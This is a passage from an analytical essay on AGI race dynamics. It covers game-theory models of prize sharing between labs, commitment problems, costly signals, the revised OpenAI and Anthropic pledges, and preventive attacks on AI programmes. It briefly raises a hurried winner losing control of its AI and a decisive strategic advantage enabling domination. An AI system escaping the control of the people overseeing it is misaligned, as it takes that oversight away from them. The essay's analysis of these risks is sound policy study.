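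Real racers also differ in how safe their AGI would be, or think they do. Suppose a player believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent. Letting the rival go first then adds 1 to the player's expected loss from a catastrophe, which equals the cost of deployment. This player would deploy AGI of almost any value, even if the prize were split equally. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and finds it in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Sharing the proceeds does not reduce this motive, though evidence that the rival is careful might.

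A guaranteed share could attract new racers too. If the winner in the main example has promised 44 percent to the losers as a group and a third player joins, each loser gets 22 percent while the winner still keeps 56 percent. The gap between winning and losing then triples, from 11 percentage points to 33, and the race threshold drops from 11.25 to 3.75.

In Gan's model, each lab races harder as the number of competitors grows. Each lab puts 11 percent of its computing power into making AI more capable when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and the maximum of 95 percent when there are four. If each additional lab adds its own danger instead of taking on part of a fixed total, a lab's research may fall as others enter, but the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculates. The parties could limit shares of the prize to those already in the race when they sign the agreement,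 but outsiders would then have no guarantee of a share and just as much reason to hurry as before.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

In Gan's model, three labs go through the dangerous period of an intelligence explosion. Faster research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a rule held every lab to the same research effort, chosen in their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent.

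The labs hurry for two reasons. A lab that speeds up takes some of the others' chance of winning, and it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the rest falls on its competitors. Gan calculates that removing only the contest to win would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. If the contest remained but each lab counted all the danger it added, the chance would fall to 33 percent.

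The two causes reinforce each other, so how much the contest matters depends on which cause is removed first. The table shows how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears when the contest is removed.

| | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
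| Gap closed by removing the contest after labs already count all the danger they add | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The average is a fair way to divide the blame between the two causes, but the higher figures are more relevant for judging a deal to share the prize. Labs today do not bear all of the harm they risk causing, so a deal signed now would remove the contest while that problem remained.

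Removing the contest means that speed has no effect on what a lab earns, which is a lot to ask. But in Gan's model, partial sharing also reduces the risk a good deal. In the 75 percent case, the winner ends up with two thirds of the industry's value and each loser with a sixth. If the labs agreed to divide half of the winner's prize equally, the winner would get half of the total and each loser a quarter. By Gan's figures, the dangerous period would then last about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent. A modest share achieves much less in Tan's model, because its players make a single decision about whether to be first, while Gan's labs adjust their speed gradually and gain from delay, which makes their own AI safer.

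The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, the other motives account for that much research without any contest. So if AGI is fairly safe, sharing the prize will do little to slow its development, but there is also less need to slow it.

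Gan also considers labs that share their technology. If every lab published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all of them equally. Both causes of haste would disappear, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, though, labs publish late and keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

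### What the White House accord changes

The White House accord of September 2026 addresses neither cause. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it sets no penalties and does not settle who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply. The text, which Gan quotes, leaves legislation for later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Even if the steps became compulsory, each lab could still go as fast as it liked, and the winner's prize would be unchanged.

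The audits could still reduce the danger if they led labs to take more care. In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would not fall further because the labs would respond to the lower danger by raising the share they devote to speed from 50 to 75 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

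A voluntary promise to go slower would also achieve little unless everyone made it. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. The accord is far from covering everyone. Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese company signed either.

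### When the danger itself slows the racers

Other models contradict Tan's surprising claim that a worse catastrophe deters nobody. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

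A country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating when the other does not, at a cost of c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is larger, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does best by accelerating too.

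Sharing the prize narrows the difference between A and B, which can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose that the winner gets 90 and the loser 10, that a country has a 20 percent chance of being first if it holds back while the other accelerates, and that c is 20. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected prize by 24, which is more than c, so both countries race. If the countries agree to move 10 from the winner to the loser, the gain falls to 18, which is less than c, and mutual restraint becomes possible.

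Mutual restraint would still be fragile. With those terms, a country should hold back only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the other will too, since the 18 it would gain by accelerating is 90 percent of 20. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, a country gains only 6 by accelerating, so 30 percent confidence is enough. A larger share for the loser therefore lets countries hold back with much less trust in each other.

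The example also shows where Tan's model and the RAND model differ. Against a rival that is already accelerating, a country incurs c whatever it does, so the danger cancels out, as it does in Tan's equations. The danger can deter a country from accelerating only if that country's own restraint might prevent it. Tan similarly says that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while his own describes a race in progress. Which model fits the United States and China depends on whether each government thinks the other could still be persuaded to slow down.

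*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens. If the risk is low, racing is the only possible outcome. If it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer stable, because a leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or show restraint, depending on what they expect of each other.

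A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, and safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. The middle range begins when the effective risk of disaster reaches (1 − g)(α − β), where restraint becomes possible, and ends at (1 − g)α, above which racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh do not include a shared prize, but their formulas suggest that giving each firm a stake in its rival's profits would reduce what it gains by pulling ahead (α) but not what both gain by advancing together (α − β). Restraint would become possible at the same risk as before, but racing would become unstable at a lower one. Sharing would therefore help most where the firms could already cooperate but might fail to.

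Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress. A firm that can keep a new model secret for a long time can build up a large lead before its rival reacts, which can make restraint impossible at intermediate levels of risk. Armstrong and his co-authors found, by contrast, that teams took more risks the more they knew about each other's skill, probably because teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond seems more realistic for a long race between governments that watch each other closely.

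### Limiting speed directly

The parties could instead limit the speed of AI development without changing how the prize is divided. The most detailed proposal is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades.

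The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. The coalition would also find existing AI chips, track new ones and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. If sanctions and other pressure failed, the coalition could disrupt forbidden projects. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up America's lead, and say the political will for it does not yet exist.

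The main deal between the United States and China would postpone the prize, so there is little need to divide it. The proposal offers other countries benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure to attract them to the agreement. Their participation matters because a halt by the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. A halt by the United States without China would gain about six months.

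*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends combining a limit on the speed of AI development with wide sharing. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the two countries agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, then spend a decade learning to keep AI's goals in line with people's and spreading the technology's power widely. The plan requires little economic sacrifice, since output in the scenario still roughly doubles every year, but it does require China's agreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its linchpin.

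In Gan's model, a common speed limit is safer than a shared prize. If going at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, the limit reduces the risk to 6 percent, while sharing the prize, which removes the contest, reduces it to 12 percent. But a lab that secretly broke the limit would improve its odds of winning, and the contest accounts for about 94 percent of what it would gain from going slightly faster. If the labs also shared the prize, they would have much less reason to cheat, and inspectors would have an easier job.

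Tan makes a related argument about verification, the methods each side uses to check on the other. If inspectors can show that a laggard is years away from AGI, the leader no longer has to worry about losing the race and can wait until deployment is worthwhile for its own sake. In the main example, it would wait until AGI was worth 6.25 instead of 1.25. Verification therefore reduces the pressure to race while both sides are far from AGI.

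When the leader gets close to AGI, the laggard learns from the same inspections that it is about to lose everything, and it may rush out an unsafe system while it still can. Verification without prize sharing therefore replaces a continuous race with a quiet period and a final sprint. If the laggard is sure of a substantial share of the gains, it can let the leader finish first without rushing.

The RAND model supports this. In the version by Abraham and colleagues where the two countries choose again each year, profits from ordinary AI before AGI can keep both countries at a slower pace as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive the following year. As its arrival becomes more probable, those profits matter less relative to the prize.

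Tan's argument is less damaging to MIRI's proposal, because a ban that worked would keep both sides too far from the goal to sprint. The danger would return if the ban broke down or the parties decided to lift it. Scher and colleagues would keep the ban only until superintelligence can be developed safely, and Plan A sets a date for the end of its delay, so under either plan countries would eventually get close to the goal. If they had not agreed by then on who would get what, they would have good reason to race.

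### If racing is already a mistake

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in anyone's self-interest. They say it greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and leaves safety researchers too little time. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, which would make the prize smaller than racers suppose. They think cooperation would deliver most of the benefits at much less risk.

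Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, racing for it would look necessary but be extremely dangerous, because it would give rivals who fear losing a reason to attack, and a hurried winner might lose control of what it built.

If these critics are right, elaborate promises about dividing the gains are less necessary. Governments would mainly need to understand their situation, and each would then hold back without being paid to. This would be much easier to arrange than a treaty distributing most of the world's future wealth.

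The argument is convincing as a case against everyone racing, but weaker as advice to a government whose rival has already started. In the example where AGI is worth 5, both players know that they would be better off if neither raced, but each would still deploy if it expected the other to, because −1 is better than −4. Understanding the danger helps them only if each also believes that the other will act on that understanding. Tan notes that American and Chinese AI development accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while experts were giving their loudest warnings.

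The two lines of criticism also have different implications for prize sharing. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a loser would keep its independence and much of its wealth, then losing is already tolerable, and a modest additional share might be enough. If Katzke and Futerman are right to assume that the winner could take everything, mutual restraint is still the better outcome, but each side needs to be very sure of the other before it risks slowing down. A guaranteed share would reduce the confidence each side needs. In the RAND example, a 60/40 split lowered it to 30 percent. But this works only if the laggard expects a winner with overwhelming power to hand over the promised 40 percent.

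## Why a promise about later conduct is hard to believe

A laggard has good reason to doubt that the winner will hand over a promised share. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides want a bargain, but they know from the start that one of them will later gain by breaking it, so the bargain can fail even if everyone who makes it is sincere.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) how people can gain by giving up some of their freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If he says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But he could make an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he will pay no more than that. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can see that $16,000 really is his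 limit.

The bet is weak because the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel it. Schelling pointed out that most commitments by contract only move the negotiation to somebody else in this way. The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI had no third person, so it lasted only until both companies were willing to drop it.

A buyer may bind himself to get a better price, but people also make promises to reassure the other side, and they need to whenever a bargain leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations because few people would lend to a company they could not take to court. Where there is no court, it can be impossible to make a promise believable. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but both men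 know that once free he will have every reason to talk. One desperate remedy is for the prisoner to do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then use blackmail to keep him quiet.

A laggard that lets its rival reach AGI first is in the kidnapper's position. Today it can still obstruct the leader, for example by sabotage or the threat of war. It would give up that power in return for a promise about what the leader will do once the leader has nothing left to fear.

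Schelling also had a gentler remedy, dividing a large bargain into small ones. If two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other does too, each may fear that the other will cheat. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one small contribution, and each has a reason to keep going. Governments could build up trust this way before AGI, starting with minor agreements. The method works much less well after AGI, when the winner makes all the payments and the loser has nothing to withhold if the winner misses one.

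### Reasoning backwards from the day the promise falls due

Game theorists analyse such promises by working backwards from the time they must be kept. Suppose that AGI is worth 10,000 units and that the leader has promised the laggard half. When the time comes to share, the leader would have a 95 percent chance of winning a conflict, and the fighting would destroy a tenth of the total. Both states are risk-neutral. On average, fighting would leave the leader with 8,550 units and the laggard with 450.

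These numbers matter even if the two states never fight. If the leader offers 451 units instead of the promised 5,000, the laggard does better to accept than to go to war, so the leader has no reason to offer more. The laggard can work this out before AGI, so it should value the promise of 5,000 units at about 450, however honest the leader is when making it.

Fearon gave this argument its standard form in 1995. In his model, one state becomes stronger between the first period and the second. It can concede everything in the first period, but it cannot bind itself not to use its new strength in the second, when it will demand as much as the other side will tolerate. Both states know exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, and neither is bent on conquest. The weaker state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack.

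Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise never to press its Balkan claims so hard that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia could have pressed them anyway, and Austria would have had to give way, so Fearon thinks the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He thinks this fear made Berlin readier to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself. The Soviet Union's 1939 war with Finland fits the argument more closely. The Soviet government wanted a few tiny islands, and the Finns refused, partly because they feared Stalin might use the islands to demand more.

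Repeated dealings often keep people honest, because anyone who cheats today loses business tomorrow. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this may not help here. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter this by threatening to punish it later, because he would be dead. A state that expects to lose its independence for good is in much the same position.

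Powell generalised the argument. Nobody can credibly promise to accept less than they could get by force, so there is an upper limit on what a rising power can promise:

largest credible promise = total − what the promiser could get by force

With the numbers above, the limit is 10,000 − 8,550, or 1,450 units. The leader could also pay something in advance, but in Forethought's example the two states together own only 20 units today, a tiny amount compared with what AGI will bring.

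The limit of 1,450 is higher than the 450 units that the laggard could expect in the first calculation because the two cases differ in who would have to start the fight. A leader that holds everything can refuse to hand over a share, and the laggard must then fight or accept. If the laggard already holds its share, the leader must fight to take it, and fighting brings heavy losses. The table shows both cases.

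| Leader's chance of winning a conflict after AGI | What the leader could get by force | Largest share that is safe if the laggard already holds it | What a promised share is worth if the leader must hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 5,500 | 4,500 |
| 75% | 6,750 | 3,250 | 2,250 |
| 95% | 8,550 | 1,450 | 450 |
| 100% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100%, and fighting does no damage | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

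The last row describes a complete decisive strategic advantage (DSA), where no promise is credible. In the other rows, a laggard is safer with assets that it already controls than with a claim on the leader's income. Fearon similarly argues that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of its new military strength if that saves it from attack. European powers that gained territory used to do something like this by letting their rivals take "compensation".

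If the laggard holds half the total, or 5,000 units, its share is safe only if the leader's chance of winning a conflict is below about 56 percent. Risk aversion raises that threshold to about 94 percent if the leader has the logarithmic utility from Forethought's example and the loser is left with one unit. So an equal division could survive a fairly large imbalance of power, though not a DSA.

The speed at which power shifts matters too. Powell finds that bargains break down when power shifts by more in one round of bargaining than the states gain by not fighting. If fighting destroys a tenth of the total and both states are patient, one jump of about 11 percentage points in a state's chance of winning is enough. An intelligence explosion could easily produce a jump of that size between two summits. If power shifts slowly, the parties can adjust their terms a little at a time, and no single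 adjustment is worth fighting over. This avoids war, but the promise is still broken because the laggard's share shrinks towards whatever it could defend.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It treats the commitment problem as more dangerous than the other cause of war Fearon identified, which is that states hide or exaggerate their strength.

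### What can change before the promise falls due

Patell and Guest divide the problem of promising restraint into two parts. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that penalties that would deter a state today may matter little to it once it is dominant. In their example, a sum of money that looks huge now will look small later if AI makes the economy grow enormously.

In Forethought's example, the United States promises China half of the 10,000 units and stakes everything it owns today, 10 units, on keeping its word. If it broke the promise, it would lose 10 units and gain 5,000. Risk aversion does not help much, because on the logarithmic scale the extra 5,000 units raise its utility by 0.3, while losing the stake lowers it by 0.0004. A penalty has to grow with the winner's wealth to have any effect.

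The threat of a damaged reputation has the same weakness. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. Its own voters may not object to a broken promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if they profit from it.

Patell and Guest still doubt that a winner would lose all reason to care about its reputation. A country might prefer being an admired and prosperous leader to ruling everyone else as a tyrant. This preference may matter more than it seems to, at least when the promise is about money. Someone with 5,000 units already has more than nine tenths of the utility that 10,000 would bring, so even a mild dislike of breaking their word could be enough to make them pay. This is the best reason to hope that a rich winner would be generous, but a laggard cannot check in advance whether the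 winner will care about keeping its word.

The second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge may change, or the same people may come to want different things. In game theory, a "type" is a hidden characteristic of a player, which here means how much a state would want to exploit a DSA. In standard models, a player's type never changes. But governments lose elections, and nobody in office has experienced the kind of power a DSA would bring. A rival may reasonably suspect that such power would corrupt them.

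If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a restrained government will give way to an aggressive one, the chance that this happens within five years is 41 percent. The earlier the parties sign, the longer they have to wait for the promise to fall due, and the larger this risk grows. This is a problem for the insurance argument, which favours signing early.

A state can try to address this by appointing officials with a long record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, although they too would be in a situation they have never faced. Regular diplomacy probably helps more, because each meeting gives the rival new evidence about whether the leader's aims have changed. But private assurances are what game theorists call cheap talk. Giving them requires no sacrifice, so a government that intends to break them can give them as easily as one that intends to keep them.

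### Four kinds of costly signal

Because a state can easily make promises it doesn't mean, states sometimes try to prove their intentions by taking on a burden, which is known as a costly signal. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts these signals by when the state bears the burden and whether its size depends on what the state does later.

A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word. For example, an American president could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would be a public disgrace.

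A sunk cost is one that a state pays immediately, whatever it does later. In a crisis, a state may mobilise its troops partly to show that it cares enough about the dispute to bear the expense. A state that wanted to show restraint could spend heavily on making its AI systems follow published rules reliably. This would be weak evidence of restraint, since any government would want its AI to follow instructions.

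Like sunk costs, installment costs fall on the state whatever it does, but they come later. In Quek's example of a military base in an ally's territory, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost.

A state pays reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them later, depending on how it behaves. Bomb shelters are expensive but save lives in a war, so building them suggests that a government is prepared to fight. To signal restraint, the state would have to recover its money by keeping the peace. For example, it could place assets in escrow with a third party that returns them only if the state keeps its promise.

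Sunk and installment costs can work well for showing that a state is willing to fight, because a state that cares more about the dispute will accept higher costs. They fail as signals of restraint because an aggressive state has a stronger incentive to appear restrained than a restrained state does. Both want to avoid an attack while they are building AGI, but the aggressive state wants this more because it expects to dominate everyone afterwards. It will therefore accept any cost that a restrained state would accept, and wait until it has AGI.

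### The signalling game

Patell and Guest set this out as a game between a leader and its rival, in three stages:

1. The leader learns its type. If it is restrained, it would gain nothing from dominating the rival. If it is aggressive, it would gain V. The rival knows only the odds. The leader then chooses a signal that costs m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. War costs each side c and ends the game.
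3. If the rival has not attacked, the leader gets a DSA and decides whether to exploit it. If it does, the rival loses more than it would have lost in a war.

If the leader does not exploit its advantage, both sides get their peacetime payoff, which the game sets at zero.

Suppose that the leader ties its hands, so that m is a penalty for breaking its word. At the last stage, an aggressive leader gets V − m if it exploits its advantage and zero if it doesn't. It keeps its promise only if

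m ≥ V

If dominance is worth 100 and the penalty for breaking a promise is 60, an aggressive leader still gains 40 by breaking it. Its rival can work this out, so the penalty does not reassure the rival about an aggressive leader. If the penalty is 100 or more, an aggressive leader gains nothing by breaking its promise.

When the penalty is large enough, both types of leader make the promise and keep it. The rival doesn't need to know which type it faced, and never finds out. The signal works by changing what an aggressive leader will want to do, as the bet did for the house buyer, and a leader that behaves well loses nothing by sending it.

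A sunk cost could make the leader's promise believable only by revealing whether the leader is restrained or aggressive, and it does not reveal this. Suppose that each side would lose 30 in a war and that the rival will attack unless the leader pays the sunk cost. A restrained leader will pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader will pay up to 130, because it also expects to gain 100 later. The aggressive leader will therefore pay any amount that the restrained leader would, so the rival cannot tell them apart by the payment. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

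The table compares the four signals when the cost is 60 and dominance is worth 100.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Extra gain to an aggressive leader from breaking its word | Cost needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | 40 | At least 100 |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does | 100 | None is enough |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | 100 | None is enough |
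| Reducible costs | Now, with the money back if it keeps its word | 40 | At least 100 |

Reducible costs need to be as large as the penalty for tied hands, but the leader gives up the assets in advance, so nobody has to collect a fine from a state that may be too powerful to punish. The leader might still be able to take the assets back by force.

Tied hands would reveal the leader's type in one unusual case. An aggressive leader might prefer a war now to leaving its advantage unused and letting its rival catch up. If the penalty in this example were also at least 130, the aggressive leader would refuse to make the promise and only restrained leaders would sign. This is little comfort, because the rival would then know which leaders to attack.

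Patell and Guest also add to the game a probability that a restrained leader becomes aggressive before the last stage, and find that a signal that would otherwise have reassured the rival may no longer do so. If that probability is high enough relative to the losses from war and from domination, the rival attacks despite the signal. A penalty of 100 should bind a leader who becomes aggressive just as well as one who always was, unless the new leader values dominance more than anybody expected. A successor who would gain 150 from dominance would still be 50 ahead after the penalty. So a penalty has to be large enough to deter the most ambitious government that might be in power when AGI arrives, and the present government's good character offers little protection.

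Two features of the game make promises look weaker than they may be. First, it has only two types of leader, while real leaders presumably vary in how much they would value dominance. A penalty of 60 would deter every leader who would gain less than 60 by breaking the promise, so a rival could find it useful even if it isn't sufficient. Second, the game assumes that the leader will get a DSA and keep it. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs the promise to hold only until then.

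The condition m ≥ V is still hard to meet. The penalty must be at least as large as the value of dominating the world, and someone must be able to impose it on the dominant state.

### What happened to OpenAI's pledge to stand aside

AI companies have already made promises about how they will behave as AGI approaches. None of them is dominant yet, so their record provides little evidence of how a winner would behave. It does show how well companies keep such promises while rivals, customers and governments can still punish them for breaking them, a threat that should make companies more likely to keep their word.

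In 2018, OpenAI pledged to stand aside and help if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI, saying it worried that the last stage of the race would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. Some years later, *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the pledge, along with OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival met the pledge's conditions. Schelling pointed out that people often have to tie a bargain to something they can observe, even if it is not quite what they care about. For example, someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot see how the voter voted, so he may have to pay only if his candidate wins. The charter's typical trigger is a rival having a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, which nobody can observe. OpenAI could have chosen a cruder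 test, such as a rival's score on an agreed set of tasks, and had an outside panel apply it. That test would have been less accurate but much harder to evade.

OpenAI promised to help whichever project qualifies, and that project would have a hard time enforcing that promise until OpenAI makes an agreement with it. In terms of the signalling game, the penalty for breaking the promise is almost entirely embarrassment.

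OpenAI's website still carried the charter in June 2026. But in a public policy agenda dated June 3, OpenAI (2026) wrote that five core principles guide its work. Altman had published these principles in April, and they leave out the charter's pledge. According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, they also put more weight on economic benefits than the charter did.

This looks mostly like a type shift. The organisation that made the pledge was a nonprofit research laboratory, while today's OpenAI has a large business and outside shareholders. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission when the company restructured. Six changes in nine years is an average of one every 18 months, shorter than the two-year period in the charter's typical trigger. A change of wording doesn't always mean a change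 of aims, so a rival that relied on the pledge would have to guess which changes mattered.

OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stand aside raises only a mild form of the power shift problem. The pledge would apply when OpenAI was behind, so the company would not be too powerful to punish. But it would have far more to lose by standing aside than it did in 2018, while the embarrassment of refusing has probably grown much less. The gain from breaking the promise has therefore grown faster than the penalty, as it would for a state on its way to dominance.

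Altman's promise to be open about such changes should help outsiders notice a type shift, but someone who has already relied on the old principles may learn of the change too late.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed to pausing development if its safety measures could not keep up with what its models could do, whether or not other companies did the same. It dropped this commitment in February 2026.

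A unilateral pause is expensive and, as Gan's model suggests, does much less good than a rule that binds every lab. This is a reasonable argument against promising to pause, but a weaker one for withdrawing the promise later, because such a promise matters only when pausing is expensive and competitors are pressing ahead. If a company can drop its promise under those conditions, the promise gives rivals little reason to slow down.

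Anthropic was no harder to punish than OpenAI, so the power shift problem explains little here. The case better fits the type shift problem, in the broad sense that a company can change its view of what it ought to do without any change in its power. Anthropic had written the commitment itself and could rewrite it. A promise to pause if the other leading labs also paused would have been easier to keep, and so easier to believe, but it would have required their agreement and a way to check that they had paused.

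## Security assurances and the risk of preventive war

A laggard that does not believe the leader's promises can attack the leader's AI programme. Political scientists call this preventive war, a war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that the attack has to come before the AI is finished, because afterwards the leader may be too strong to hurt.

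The laggard could carry out such an attack without invading, by using missiles, cyberattacks, saboteurs or assassins. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them as possible targets. A security assurance is meant to persuade the laggard that it will survive the leader's success without attacking.

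### When an attack looks worthwhile

In the signalling game of Patell and Guest, a laggard that attacks pays the cost of war, c. A laggard that waits runs a risk p that the leader will subjugate it, which would be a larger loss, L. Attacking looks worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose that the laggard would lose 100 if it were subjugated and 30 if it went to war. It will attack if it thinks the risk of subjugation is above 30 percent. An assurance that brings its estimate below 30 percent is therefore enough to prevent an attack, even if the laggard still doesn't believe it is safe.

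That probability is the product of three others: the chance that a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is possible, the chance that the rival gets one if it is possible, and the chance that a rival with a DSA would subjugate the laggard. If the laggard puts these at 50, 80 and 90 percent, the risk is 36 percent and it attacks. If an assurance lowers only the last figure, to 70 percent, the risk falls to 28 percent and the laggard waits.

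| Chance that a DSA is possible | Chance that the rival gets it | How sure the laggard can be of misuse and still wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Up to 30% |
| 80% | 80% | Up to 47% |
| 50% | 80% | Up to 75% |
| 50% | 50% | Completely sure |

In the last row, a laggard that is certain its rival has bad intentions still has no reason to go to war, because it doubts the rival will ever be able to act on them. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible than it first appears.

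The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, though. A government that puts its own survival above everything might count subjugation as a loss of 1,000, and would then attack if it thought the probability of subjugation was above 3 percent. No promise is likely to reduce its fear that far. Sharing the gains raises the threshold. If the laggard expects a share worth 20 in a peaceful outcome, and would forfeit it by attacking, the threshold rises from 30 to about 42 percent.

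The formula also assumes that the attack works. If a strike had only a 60 percent chance of stopping the leader, it would be worthwhile only if the risk of subjugation were above 50 percent. Covert sabotage is even less likely to work, but the attacker loses much less by trying it. If the attacker would lose 3 and the sabotage works one time in five, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 15 percent. So an assurance that lowers the perceived risk from 36 to 28 percent would prevent the war but not the sabotage.

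### How likely an attack is

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would act against a rival that was building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this view in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. Frontier AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most labs have lax security. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models.

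Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. They think a state can race for it without a serious risk of war only if it can keep the project secret, or if its rivals either don't understand the stakes or think they can still win. They expect a frightened rival to consider a limited strike, betting that the United States would not start a nuclear war over some data centres.

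RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) are much less worried. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If they are right, the state that gets AGI first may be more dangerous than the laggard, and an assurance to the laggard should cover its AI programme as well as its territory. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND researchers think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be quick and the first mover's lead to last.

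History offers some support to both sides. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. But the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s or China's in the 1960s, although officials discussed attacking both. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China now has hundreds.

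Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the question. He is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and he splits the case for an attack on a leading American project into three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
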